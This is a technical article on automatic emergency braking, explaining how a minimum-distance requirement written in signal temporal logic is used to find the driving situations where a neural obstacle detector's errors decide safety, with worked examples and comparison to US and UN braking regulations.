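# Deriving input constraints for a neural component from a system-level requirement: the case of automatic emergency braking

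## Automatic emergency braking and why its neural detector has no specification of its own

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors to monitor the road ahead of a car and software to determine whether a crash is imminent. If it is, and the driver has not braked or has braked too gently, the system applies the brakes. In 2016, twenty carmakers pledged to put AEB on at least 95% of the cars, pickups and vans they sell in the United States. They have now met the last part of that pledge, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. But preliminary government tests found that model-year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, cited those tests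 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its November 2026 proposal to move the main deadline for a stricter federal standard from 2029 to 2031.

When one of the sensors is a camera, a neural network usually detects obstacles in its images. Engineers normally check a component against its specification, a precise statement of what the component must do, but nobody has a precise statement of what it means to recognise an obstacle. It is easier to specify what the whole car must do, which is keep a minimum distance from other objects. Engineers can try to work backwards from this requirement to the driving situations in which the network's output determines whether the car is safe. They can then work out which images the camera would take in those situations and search them for errors, since errors there affect safety.

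### The braking loop

The standard worked example comes from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). A cyber-physical system joins software to a physical process. The braking system in the example has a camera and a detector, which is a neural network that takes the camera's images and reports whether an obstacle is present. In other designs the detector also reports how far away the obstacle is. The controller is an ordinary program that uses the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle to determine when to brake. Control engineers call the vehicle itself, including its transmission and brakes, the plant. The surroundings are everything else, including other road users, the light, and the driver, who may or may not react.

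Dreossi and colleagues simulated two versions of the system. In the more detailed one, the car also has radar, which measures distance exactly but only out to 30 metres. Beyond that range, the controller depends on the camera and the network.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph, about 11 metres per second, and a stationary car is in the road 40 metres ahead. The camera takes a picture, and the network labels it "car" or "no car". The radar contributes nothing at this distance. If the label is "car", the controller switches from its safe mode to a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver does nothing, the controller switches to a braking mode and slows the car itself. A further mode applies full braking to soften a crash that the system can no longer avoid. As the car slows, the gap closes a little less quickly, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly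 different place. The network then labels that picture, and the cycle repeats.

If the label is "no car", the controller stays in safe mode, and the car holds its speed and covers the 10 metres to the edge of radar range in about 0.9 seconds. Whether those 0.9 seconds matter depends on the speed, the brakes and the remaining distance, so the image alone is not enough to tell.

The system is a closed loop because the detector's output changes the car's motion, which changes the next image. This arrangement is still a common test case. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), on requirements for machine-learning systems, uses the same division into a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller with fixed logic.

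### Why nobody can write down "detects every vehicle"

Formal methods is the branch of computer science concerned with stating properties of systems mathematically and trying to prove them. A first attempt at a formal property for the detector might be that, for every image x, if x shows a vehicle, then f(x) = 1, where f is the network and 1 is its label for "vehicle". The condition f(x) = 1 is easy to state formally, but there is no definition of "shows a vehicle" in terms of pixel values.

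Seshia (2021) asks, on a slide in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, "How do you specify 'a car'?" A definition would presumably have to include a car half hidden behind a van. It would have to exclude a photograph of a car on a billboard and a reflection in a shop window, though the pixels may be much the same as for a real car. A car on the back of a transporter is a vehicle, but perhaps not one to report separately. Cyclists, pedestrians and all other road users would need similar definitions. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a formal definition of each type of road user is "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

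A complete definition of what to detect that a computer could evaluate from the pixels would itself be a perfect detector, and the carmaker could install it instead of the network. People train networks for this task because they cannot write that definition. A vision program written by hand would have no better specification, because the difficulty lies in the task rather than in neural networks.

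Instead of a specification, developers have a set of images that people have labelled. The labels define the correct answer only for those images. Developers can use them to compute an error rate, which is the number of false alarms plus the number of misses, divided by the number of test images. This rate is useful, but it gives a missed car at 40 metres the same weight as a missed car that the radar has already detected.

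Without a specification, engineers can't formally prove that the detector is correct. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that specifications are also the basis for unit tests, modular design, and assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers show that each part meets its specification provided the parts it interacts with meet theirs. This reasoning can't be completed if one part has no specification.

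While the car is moving, it must stay more than some minimum distance, say 5 metres, from any object. This is a system-level requirement, also called an end-to-end specification, because it applies to the whole closed loop of car, software and surroundings. It can be written in one line of temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. It is stated in terms of positions and motion, and Seshia notes that the network's inputs and outputs do not appear in it.

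In a simulator, a requirement about "any object" can be checked without defining what an object is, because the program placed the objects in the scene and can calculate the distance from their coordinates. On a test track, regulators specify the objects. The US standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires that the car make no contact with a dummy vehicle or with adult and child mannequins, and it describes those test devices in detail, including how they appear to radar. The tests therefore need no general definition of "car" or "pedestrian". In one test, the car approaches a stopped dummy vehicle at a speed anywhere between 10 and 80 km/h, with nobody touching the brake pedal, and the run ends when the car stops short or hits it. On an open road, someone does have to decide what counts as an object, and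 a requirement that is precise in simulation is useful there only to the extent that the simulator includes the things a car might meet.

### Adversarial examples, and three doubts about them

Most research on errors in image networks has studied the network alone, and much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Typically the researcher takes an image x that the network labels correctly and looks for the smallest change δ, measured by some distance on pixel values, that makes the network's output f(x + δ) a wrong label. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. In an example that Seshia reproduces, the network labels an altered picture of a street sign as a bird house. A network is locally robust around x if no change below a chosen size can produce a wrong label. Local robustness became a popular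 substitute for a real specification because it only compares the network's answers on neighbouring images, so researchers can state it without defining a car.

One of Seshia's three questions is whether such alterations can occur on an actual road. An attacker with access to the image file can adjust each pixel separately, but rain and dirt do not change pixels independently. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls examples without context somewhat ad hoc and possibly unrealistic. It also partly answers this concern by describing work on altered objects that still fool a network after rotation, shifting and 3D rendering.

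Other changes are large in pixel terms but trivial to a driver. Suppose a passing cloud darkens a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels evenly by roughly 20 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. By Euclidean distance, the darkened image is about 60 times as far from the original as one in which a single pixel has flipped from black to white. A guarantee that covers only a small neighbourhood of the original may not cover the darkened image, although the camera will routinely meet such changes in light. The same problem arises when a car is a different colour or half a lane further to the left.

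Seshia, Desai and colleagues write in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that "not all misclassifications are equally important." If a network mistakes a lorry for a bus, the car still brakes. If it misses a stationary car at 40 metres, the error may cause a collision, or may only use up a fraction of a second that the car had to spare. Robustness around an image doesn't distinguish these cases because its definition doesn't include the car, its brakes or its speed. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) concluded in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that adversarial analysis should use the context of the whole system. On that view, an input counts as adversarial when it leads the system to violate its own requirement.

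### Looking for a failure instead of proving there is none

It is impossible to test the detector on every image. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^(1000×600×3) different images, a number with about 4.3 million digits. The camera delivers a stream of such images. Almost all of the possible images are coloured noise that the camera will never record on a road, but nobody can list the rest.

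Verification, in the strict sense, would replace the counting with proof. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property. It returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. Falsification only searches for such a run, without trying to prove that none exists. For the braking system, the search is for a starting state and a sequence of inputs that bring the simulated car too close to the obstacle. One such run shows that the simulated system violates its requirement, and anyone can replay it. If the search finds none, the system may still violate the requirement.

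Dreossi and colleagues chose falsification because, for the systems they had in mind, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". The models contain strongly nonlinear motion and sometimes black boxes whose code the analyst cannot inspect. A car whose controller switches between modes is also a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note that even for linear hybrid systems, no general algorithm can decide whether the system ever reaches a given state. The 2017 method therefore runs until it finds a violation or the computing budget runs out. Dreossi and colleagues suggested that the same scheme could support proofs, given a verifier for simplified versions of the system and a systematic way to cover the situations those versions leave undecided, but they left this for later.

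### Where the idea comes from

Before 2017, tools for falsifying physical systems and tools for fooling neural networks were largely separate. The first searched over inputs such as speeds and pedal positions but could not handle one as large as an image, while the second handled images but did not model the car. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia combined them, using each for the part it handled well and passing results between them. They presented this method at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2017 and added a second braking experiment in the 2019 journal version. To make the combination possible, they temporarily replace the network with two imaginary detectors, one always right and one always wrong. Neither requires an image, so the analyst can work out how the car behaves with each from speed and distance alone.

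The more general principle of deriving a component's requirements from the system's comes from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, whose first version dates from July 2016. In the 2020 version, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that the minimum-distance property should yield constraints on the "input-output interface" of the perception component. By 2022 they described the result for the braking example more narrowly, as constraints on the network's input space that define a region of meaningful images in which to look for errors. The group's papers differ on whether such constraints amount to a specification of the network or only indicate where to search.

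The procedure itself is short:

1. Write the minimum-distance requirement as a formula, and build a simulation of the closed loop.
2. Find the starting speeds and distances at which the car meets the requirement with a detector that is always right.
3. Do the same with a detector that is always wrong. The situations that are safe in step 2 and unsafe here are the region of uncertainty.
4. Translate that region into images, by way of a simple description of the scene (where the other car is, how bright the day is).
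5. Search those images for errors by the real network.
6. Run the full simulation with each error in place, to see whether the car violates the requirement. If none does, revise the region and search again.

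## Writing the minimum-distance requirement as a formula that can be checked

Before a program can check simulated runs against "keep your distance", the requirement must state which distance is meant, over what period it applies, and whether exactly 5 metres is acceptable. Dreossi and colleagues write the braking requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed.

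### The parts of STL that the requirement needs

A simulated run lists the car's state at each time step. Any quantity in it, such as the distance to the obstacle, is a signal, a function from time to numbers. The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a comparison that is true or false at one moment. For example, dist(t) ≥ 5 is true at time t if the obstacle is at least 5 metres away.

The operator G, for "globally" and read as "always", extends a predicate over an interval. The minimum-distance requirement is then

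G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ τ)

where τ is the threshold in metres and T is the end of the interval in seconds. A run satisfies the formula if the distance is at least τ at every moment from 0 to T. One version of the requirement also needs implication. A ⇒ B is false only at moments when A is true and B is false, so it is automatically true whenever A is false.

T has to be long enough that a car about to crash does not satisfy the requirement. In the running example (25 mph, 40 metres from a stationary car), a car that never brakes covers about 33 metres in 3 seconds. If T is 3 seconds, the car is still about 7 metres away when the interval ends, so it satisfies even a 5-metre requirement, although it crashes about 0.6 seconds later.

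### The robustness value

Besides a yes or no, STL gives each run a robustness value, a number saying by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. (It has nothing to do with a network's robustness to altered images.) For the minimum-distance requirement it is the smallest value of distance minus threshold over the run:

ρ = min over t in [0,T] of (dist(t) − τ)

Suppose a simulator records the distance five times as a car brakes for an obstacle:

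| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 40 | 22 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | |
| Distance − 2 | 38 | 20 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **+1.5** |
| Distance − 5 | 35 | 17 | 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | **−1.5** |

The car stops 3.5 metres short, and whether this run is a success depends on the threshold. It meets a 2-metre requirement with 1.5 metres to spare but misses a 5-metre requirement by the same amount.

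The value of a longer formula is computed from the values of its parts. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest value over the interval. A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it doesn't. A result of zero is inconclusive, since a car exactly 5 metres away satisfies dist ≥ 5 but not dist > 5. The general definition in the 2019 paper has a sign error. It gives the predicate p < 0 the value p, which is negative exactly when the predicate is true. The value should be −p, which is the convention the paper's experimental results follow.

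Breach, the falsification tool that Dreossi and colleagues use, searches for failures by trying to push the robustness value below zero. If one run stops 12 metres short and another 0.4 metres short, both pass a no-collision test, but their robustness values show that the second is a much better place to look for a crash. Mapping the validity domain, the set of starting conditions and inputs for which the requirement holds, requires only a yes-or-no answer for each run.

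The value depends only on the smallest distance reached, so reducing the speed of a crash does not improve it. A bump at walking pace and a crash at 40 mph both violate the formula.

### Four published versions of the requirement

The Berkeley papers use several versions of the formula for what is essentially the same braking system:

| Where it appears | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dreossi and colleagues, opening example | always more than 5 m | G (dist > 5) |
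| *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* | at least 2 m | G[0,T] (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2) |
| Dreossi and colleagues, both experiments | no collision | G ¬(dist ≤ 0), and G (‖s_car − s_cow‖ > 0) |
| Seshia and colleagues | more than Δ while moving | G (AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ) |

Here "ego" and "AV" both mean the car under test, ¬ means "not", and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two positions. The paper gives the 5-metre example only in words, and the formula is a direct translation of those words into symbols.

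Any run that stays at least 5 metres away also stays at least 2 metres away and avoids a collision. Raising the threshold can therefore shrink the set of safe starting conditions but not enlarge it, whether the detector is perfect or always wrong. The region of uncertainty, which is the difference between the safe sets for those two detectors, can grow, shrink or move. Suppose that from one starting point the radar alone can stop the car 3 metres short, while a working camera would stop it 10 metres short. Under the no-collision requirement, this start is safe whatever the network outputs, so there is no need to search its images. With a 5-metre threshold, the same start is in the region of uncertainty, where failing to detect a car can be a harmful error.

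Setting the minimum distance to zero, as the experiments do, means that every violation is a crash, so nobody has to argue about whether stopping 4 metres from a parked car is a failure. But it leaves no margin for an inaccurate simulator. A car that stops 20 centimetres short of an obstacle in the simulation passes, though slightly worse brakes on a real road would cause a collision.

Whether the formula detects a collision also depends on how distance is measured. In the first experiment, dist is the distance along the road, and some of the reported robustness values are below −20, so dist must keep falling after the car reaches the obstacle. The second experiment, in which a car must brake for a cow, uses the straight-line distance between two positions. That distance is never negative, so the robustness value of the no-collision formula can't be negative either, and a search for a negative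 value can never succeed. If the positions are the centres of the car and the cow, the formula is violated only when the centres coincide, well after the car has hit the cow. Changing > to ≥ would make the formula true of every run. Measuring the gap between the two bodies, or using a threshold large enough to allow for their size, avoids the problem.

All four versions set the minimum distance as a fixed number of metres, although the distance a car needs grows with its speed. A 5-metre gap is very short on a motorway but longer than most drivers leave in a traffic jam. The fixed threshold is acceptable in the experiments because each has one obstacle on an otherwise empty road.

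### Why the car has to be moving

Without the "moving" condition, a car waiting at a pedestrian crossing would violate a 5-metre requirement whenever someone walked past a metre in front of the bumper, even though the car was already stationary and no braking could have kept the pedestrian further away. The same would happen if another driver pulled up close behind it. The condition limits the requirement to moments when the car's own motion contributes to the short distance.

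It makes much less difference when the obstacle is stationary, as in both experiments, because a car that starts outside the threshold and ends up inside it must have been moving when it crossed. But a simulator that records the distance too rarely can miss the crossing. Suppose the car in the five-sample run above has stopped by the fourth sample. It was moving when it was 40, 22 and 9 metres away, which are all acceptable distances, and it was stationary at 3.5 metres, where the condition switches the requirement off. A program that checks only the five samples therefore passes the run against a 5-metre threshold. With more frequent samples, it would find the car moving at 4.9 metres and fail the run.

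The condition also complicates the robustness value. "Moving" has to become a predicate, for instance speed above some small v₀. The implication "if moving, then far enough away" is equivalent to "not moving, or far enough away", so the rules give

ρ = min over t of max(v₀ − v(t), dist(t) − Δ)

which compares a speed with a distance. Take v₀ = 0.1 m/s, Δ = 5 metres and an obstacle 1 metre away. A car creeping forward at 0.5 m/s gets −0.4 at that moment, and a car doing 10 m/s gets −4. If the analyst measures speed in km/h instead, the first value becomes −1.44. The sign is the same in either unit, so the verdict doesn't change, but a search that relies on the size of the number may go in a different direction.

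### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

From some starting conditions, the car will crash with any detector. At 11 metres per second, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 7.6 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 6 metres away. Dreossi and colleagues' first experiment covers speeds from 0 to 40 mph and distances from 0 to 60 metres, which includes many such starts. Their algorithm keeps the starts that fail even with a perfect detector in a separate set, then returns that set together with the failures caused by the network. Both groups are counterexamples for the car as a whole, but only the second provides information about the network. Failures in the first may be due to weak brakes, a controller that reacts too late, or a starting condition from which no car could stop in time.

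One remedy is to add an assumption to the formula, so that it requires the car to always keep its minimum distance if it starts at least a certain distance away. If the assumption covers exactly the starts that this particular car can handle with a perfect detector, the formula applies to fewer starts for a car with worse brakes, so the car can satisfy it despite the bad brakes. Basing the assumption on what a reasonable car can do on a dry road avoids this problem.

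A requirement can also be too easy to satisfy. A car that stays parked with nothing nearby satisfies all four published versions. The experiments usually rule out that exact case by starting the car with some speed, but a car that brakes to a halt on an empty road still passes. Judged only by this requirement, a detector that labels every image "car" is ideal. To exclude such solutions, engineers can add a requirement to make progress, using STL's "eventually" operator, F. For example, F[0,60] (position ≥ 500) requires the car to get at least 500 metres down the road within a minute.

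A progress requirement would still permit occasional hard braking for nothing, which can cause a crash with the car behind. None of the four formulas refers to the car behind or to the brakes. Needless braking needs its own formula, such as

G (road ahead clear ⇒ automatic deceleration < 0.25 g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so 0.25 g is about 2.5 m/s². A simulator can evaluate "road ahead clear" from the coordinates of the objects in the scene, just as it evaluates distance. False alarms also affect the derivation itself, because a detector that is always wrong raises them as well as missing cars. The figure of 0.25 g comes from the US standard, whose drafters had to deal with the same problems.

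### What the US standard requires

The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) is a continuously updated online version of US federal rules. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the version of August 2026, sets these tests for collision avoidance:

| Obstacle | Speed with no driver braking (km/h) | Speed with driver braking (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
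| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 | 70–100 | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 | 70–100 | Day |
| Vehicle ahead braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | – | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | – | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked vehicles | 10–50 | – | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 | – | Day and dark |
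| Adult walking along the car's path | 10–65 | – | Day and dark |

The standard forbids contact but sets no minimum gap, so a car that stops a centimetre short passes. The standard therefore corresponds to the no-collision formula with a threshold of zero.

The standard avoids starts from which a collision is unavoidable by fixing when each run begins. For a stopped or slower vehicle, the test starts 5 seconds before the car would hit it at constant speed. That is about 111 metres from a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h, and about 56 metres at the 25 mph of the running example. The 40-metre start in that example is about 3.6 seconds from impact. Pedestrian tests begin 4 seconds before impact. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the test instead starts with a gap of 12 to 40 metres. These starting points are the same for every car, so a car with worse brakes doesn't get an easier test.

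The system must also apply the brakes when a collision is imminent at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but no test checks that the car avoids contact above the speeds in the table. The tests also require a dry road, clean sensors and no rain or fog. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most street lighting. A camera will certainly encounter the conditions these tests exclude, and a simulated search can cover them.

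The standard has two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. Each test is run with and without the driver braking, and the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g to whatever deceleration the driver's braking produces. The second test conflicts with the published distance formulas if "distance" means the space between the bodies in any direction. A car 1.8 metres wide has about 1.35 metres on each side, so driving through violates both the 2-metre and the 5-metre requirement. If the car brakes hard to keep its distance, it fails the US test. A requirement meant for ordinary roads therefore has to be limited to objects in the car's path, and it needs a definition of that path.

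The details are not quite settled. In November 2024, NHTSA made small changes, including correcting an error in the test with the hidden child, and denied most of the petitioners' requests. A carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the following month and that it was still on hold in April 2026. The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA has proposed delaying both dates, and its proposal also asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which a distance formula leaves out.

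### How UN Regulation 152 differs

The regulation that many other countries use allows some collisions. MarkLines, an automotive information service, carries the original text, whose stated scope is to "avoid or mitigate the severity" of rear-end collisions with cars and impacts with pedestrians. Instead of forbidding contact throughout, the regulation sets maximum impact speeds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, from a site that tracks vehicle rules, a later series of amendments tightened the limits for pedestrians to match those for cars. A requirement of this kind also fits into STL:

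G (dist ≤ 0 ⇒ closing speed ≤ v_max)

With this formula, failing to detect a car matters if it raises the impact speed above the limit, even if a collision was unavoidable. The distance formulas ignore whether braking makes a crash less severe, but this one takes it into account. The region of uncertainty would therefore contain different situations, including some where a no-collision requirement could not be met.

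The regulation is "if-fitted", meaning it applies to cars that have the system, and each country decides whether to make the system compulsory. Some countries also accept the regulation in place of their own rules. The Australian Government (2021), for example, treats the regulation's car-to-car requirements as equivalent to those of a national standard. *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish edition of the consolidated text from UNECE, the UN body responsible for the regulation, includes amendments in force since 24 September 2023.

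The original text is much less exact about false braking than the US standard. Under it, real-world conditions should not cause so many false warnings or so much false braking that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. That is a sensible aim, but whether a system meets it depends on what drivers will tolerate, which a simulator of a car and an obstacle cannot calculate. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) lists a supplement that improved the appendix on assessing false reactions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* records that France submitted further proposals on false activation in September 2025.

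## Finding the driving situations in which the detector decides whether the car is safe

An analyst checks the minimum-distance formula on simulated runs, each of which needs an output from the detector at every time step. At this stage, Dreossi and colleagues take those outputs from the two imaginary detectors instead of the real network, so they don't need any images.

### A perfect detector and an always-wrong one

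The simulator places the obstacle on the road, so the correct label is available at every step. The perfect detector passes that label to the controller, and the always-wrong detector passes the opposite one. The controller, transmission and brakes are the same in both cases. Dreossi and colleagues call the car with the perfect detector the optimistic abstraction, M⁺, and the car with the always-wrong detector the pessimistic abstraction, M⁻. An abstraction is a simplified model that leaves out details the analyst doesn't need for the moment, in this case the images and everything the network does with them.

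Without images, only the starting speed and starting distance vary between runs if the obstacle is a stationary car, so each start is a point on a graph of distance against speed. The analyst simulates the car from points across the graph and checks each run against the formula. The starts whose runs satisfy the formula make up the validity domain, which is called U⁺ for the perfect detector and U⁻ for the always-wrong detector.

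The region of uncertainty is what remains of U⁺ after the analyst removes everything that is also in U⁻:

U_ROU = U⁺ \ U⁻

If the car starts in U⁻, it keeps its distance even when the detector is always wrong. A better network wouldn't help from a start outside U⁺, because the car comes too close even when the detector is always right. The region contains the remaining starts. Seshia (2017), in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, describes it as the region where the component's output "matters". *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which deals with how often automated vehicles fail, similarly defines a traffic situation as potentially dangerous if and only if a perception error will cause a collision. The two simulations make this idea computable, at least for two extreme patterns of error. Real networks are neither perfect nor always wrong, and some mixtures of right and wrong answers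 don't fall neatly between the extremes.

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* defines the validity domain as a projection, which takes all the runs that satisfy the requirement and keeps only the variables that describe the surroundings. This gives the same map as long as the start determines the whole run. Suppose instead that the road can be dry or icy, and that a car doing 20 m/s can stop in time from 50 metres only if it is dry. The projection counts this start as safe because one of its runs is. A stricter rule, which counts a start as safe only if the car can stop on every surface, would remove this start from U⁺ and therefore from the region, although on a dry road the detector may well decide the outcome. The better solution is to make grip a third axis of the map, which requires more simulations.

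### The algorithm line by line

The published algorithm has ten lines and covers a single pass, before any revision of the region:

| Line | Operation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CompFalsfy(M, φ) | Takes the simulated system M, including its network, and the requirement φ |
| 2 | [M⁺, ml] ← Decompose(M) | Takes out the network, ml, and puts the perfect detector in its place |
| 3 | [U⁺_φ, U⁺_¬φ] ← ValidityDomain(M⁺, U, φ) | Sorts the starts into those that satisfy φ and those that violate it |
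| 4 | [M⁻, ml] ← Decompose(M) | Puts the always-wrong detector in the network's place |
| 5 | [U⁻_φ, U⁻_¬φ] ← ValidityDomain(M⁻, U, φ) | Sorts the starts again |
| 6 | U_rou ← U⁺_φ \ U⁻_φ | Subtracts one validity domain from the other |
| 7 | U^ml ← MLAnalysis(ml, U_rou) | Searches images from the region for ones that the real network gets wrong |
| 8 | U^ml_¬φ ← Falsify(M, U^ml, φ) | Simulates the original system with those errors and keeps the cases that violate φ |
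| 9 | return U⁺_¬φ ∪ U^ml_¬φ | Returns the starts that fail with a perfect detector, together with the failures from line 8 |
| 10 | end | Closes the function |

Lines 2 and 4 return the same network. Dreossi and colleagues note that they could have merged them but kept them separate for clarity. U stands for the system's inputs, which, strictly speaking, include the camera's images, but lines 3 and 5 vary only the speed and distance. Line 7 is the first that needs an image.

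Line 8 uses the original system instead of the two imaginary detectors, so every failure it finds is a failure of the simulated car with its actual network. A region that is too large also does little harm, because although line 7 wastes time on images that don't matter, line 8 rejects most of the errors found there. A region that is too small is a more serious problem, because line 7 never searches outside it and no later line corrects for that.

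### A worked example with a stationary car ahead

Suppose a car approaches a stationary car on an otherwise empty road, and nobody touches the brake pedal. The moving car's radar measures distance exactly up to 30 metres, and its camera can show the stationary car from up to 60 metres away. As soon as either sensor reports the stationary car, the controller orders full braking. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds later and slow the moving car at a constant 6 m/s². The requirement is to stay at least 2 metres from the stationary car.

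At speed v, the car covers 0.5v metres during the delay. Braking at a constant rate a then takes v²/(2a) metres, which is v²/12 here. Adding the 2-metre threshold gives the distance at which a sensor must have reported the obstacle:

D(v) = 0.5v + v²/12 + 2

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), D is 10 + 33.3 + 2 = 45.3 metres.

Let the map cover speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and distances d from 0 to 60 metres. The perfect detector reports the obstacle immediately from every start on this map, so the car is safe if D(v) ≤ d. The always-wrong detector always misses the obstacle, because there is always one to miss. The controller then has to wait for the radar, which reports the obstacle at 30 metres, or immediately if the car starts closer than that. With this detector, the car is safe only if D(v) is no more than d and no more than 30. The detector therefore decides the outcome when

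30 < D(v) ≤ d ≤ 60

Setting D(v) = 30 gives v² + 6v − 336 = 0, so v = √345 − 3, or about 15.6 m/s. Up to that speed the radar is enough. Setting D(v) = 60 gives v = √705 − 3, or about 23.6 m/s. Above that speed, the car can't stop in time even if the detector reports the obstacle at 60 metres.

Three starts show the possible outcomes:

| Start | Perfect detector | Always-wrong detector | In the region? |
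|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 m/s (25 mph), 40 m | Stops 24 m short | Stops 14 m short | No |
| 20 m/s, 50 m | Stops 6.7 m short | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s | Yes |
| 25 m/s, 55 m | Hits the obstacle at 10.7 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 20.4 m/s | No |

From the second start, the car with the always-wrong detector drives 20 metres before the radar reports the obstacle, and another 10 before the brakes take effect. It brakes over the remaining 20 metres and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2×6×20), or 12.6 m/s. From the third start, a working detector roughly halves the impact speed, which could matter a great deal to the people inside. This start is still outside the region because the requirement does not depend on impact speed.

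The region's area is the integral of 60 − D(v) from 15.6 to 23.6 m/s, which is about 127. The whole map measures 30 × 60 = 1,800 in the same units, so the region takes up about 7% of it. The car is safe from 41% of the map with a detector that is always wrong, and from 48% with a perfect one. From the remaining 52%, it comes too close with any detector.

The 7% figure is the region's share of the map, not a probability, because a start at 29 m/s from 3 metres away counts as much as one that drivers face every day. It also depends on where the analyst puts the edges of the map. If the map extended to 120 metres, the region would also include every start between 15.6 and 23.6 m/s from beyond 60 metres, since the camera would still report the obstacle at 60 metres. The region would then take up 17% of the map, with no change to the car.

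### Leaving out the always-wrong detector

Dreossi and colleagues point out that the algorithm also works without lines 4 to 6, in which case line 7 searches images from all of U⁺. An earlier version of the paper contained only this shorter algorithm. The journal version uses it in an introductory example and uses the full algorithm in the Simulink study.

In the worked example, the shorter algorithm has to search 48% of the map instead of 7%. An analyst who knows the car's design can reduce this to 33% by dropping all starts closer than 30 metres, where the controller doesn't need the camera. In most of the remaining starts, the car is travelling at up to 15.6 m/s and can safely wait for the radar. Identifying these starts takes the second round of simulations or an equivalent calculation.

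A second round is usually worthwhile, because simulating a car without images takes far less computation than generating images and running a network on them. The shorter algorithm has one advantage, though, in that it doesn't assume that being always wrong is the worst a detector can do. If some other pattern of errors is worse, subtracting U⁻ can remove starts in which the real network causes a crash, while the shorter algorithm keeps them.

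### The Simulink study

Dreossi and colleagues applied the full algorithm to a model built in Simulink, a program for simulating physical systems and their controllers. The simulated car has a four-speed automatic transmission. The braking system uses the car's speed, the obstacle's speed and the distance between them to calculate the time to collision and a set of safety indices, which determine when it changes mode.

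The starting speeds range from 0 to 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and the starting distances from 0 to 60 metres, and the car ahead is stationary. The radar has the same 30-metre range as in the worked example, but the threshold is zero instead of 2 metres. The whole study, including the later work on images, ran on a desktop computer.

The result is three maps with starting speed on the horizontal axis and starting distance on the vertical axis. A dotted line at 30 metres marks the distance beyond which the controller uses the network.

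- The first map shows the car with the perfect detector. Starts that satisfy the requirement are green and starts that violate it are red.
- The second shows the car with the always-wrong detector in the same colours.
- The third shows the region of uncertainty in yellow.

Neither imaginary detector affects the car below the dotted line, so the first two maps should be identical there. Comparing them is an easy way to check the simulation, since any difference would mean that the controller uses the network where it isn't supposed to. Above the line, the yellow region contains starting conditions such as a speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 metres, which Dreossi and colleagues later tested with images.

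### Estimating a validity domain by sampling

The worked example has a formula for the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. A simulated car with gears and a controller that switches modes usually has no such formula, so a tool such as Breach has to estimate the boundary by running the simulation many times. Verimag, the French laboratory that hosts Breach's home page, lists several ways to do this on a Simulink model, including random tests and parameter sweeps, which step through evenly spaced values. To estimate a validity domain, the analyst can sweep through speeds and distances, check each run against the requirement and colour the point green or red. The analyst has to guess the colours between the simulated points.

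The quality of the guess depends on the spacing. Here is what three sweeps would find in the worked example:

| Speeds every | Distances every | Starts | Starts in the region | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 10 m | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 49 | 2 | 4.1% |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 1,891 | 133 | 7.0% |

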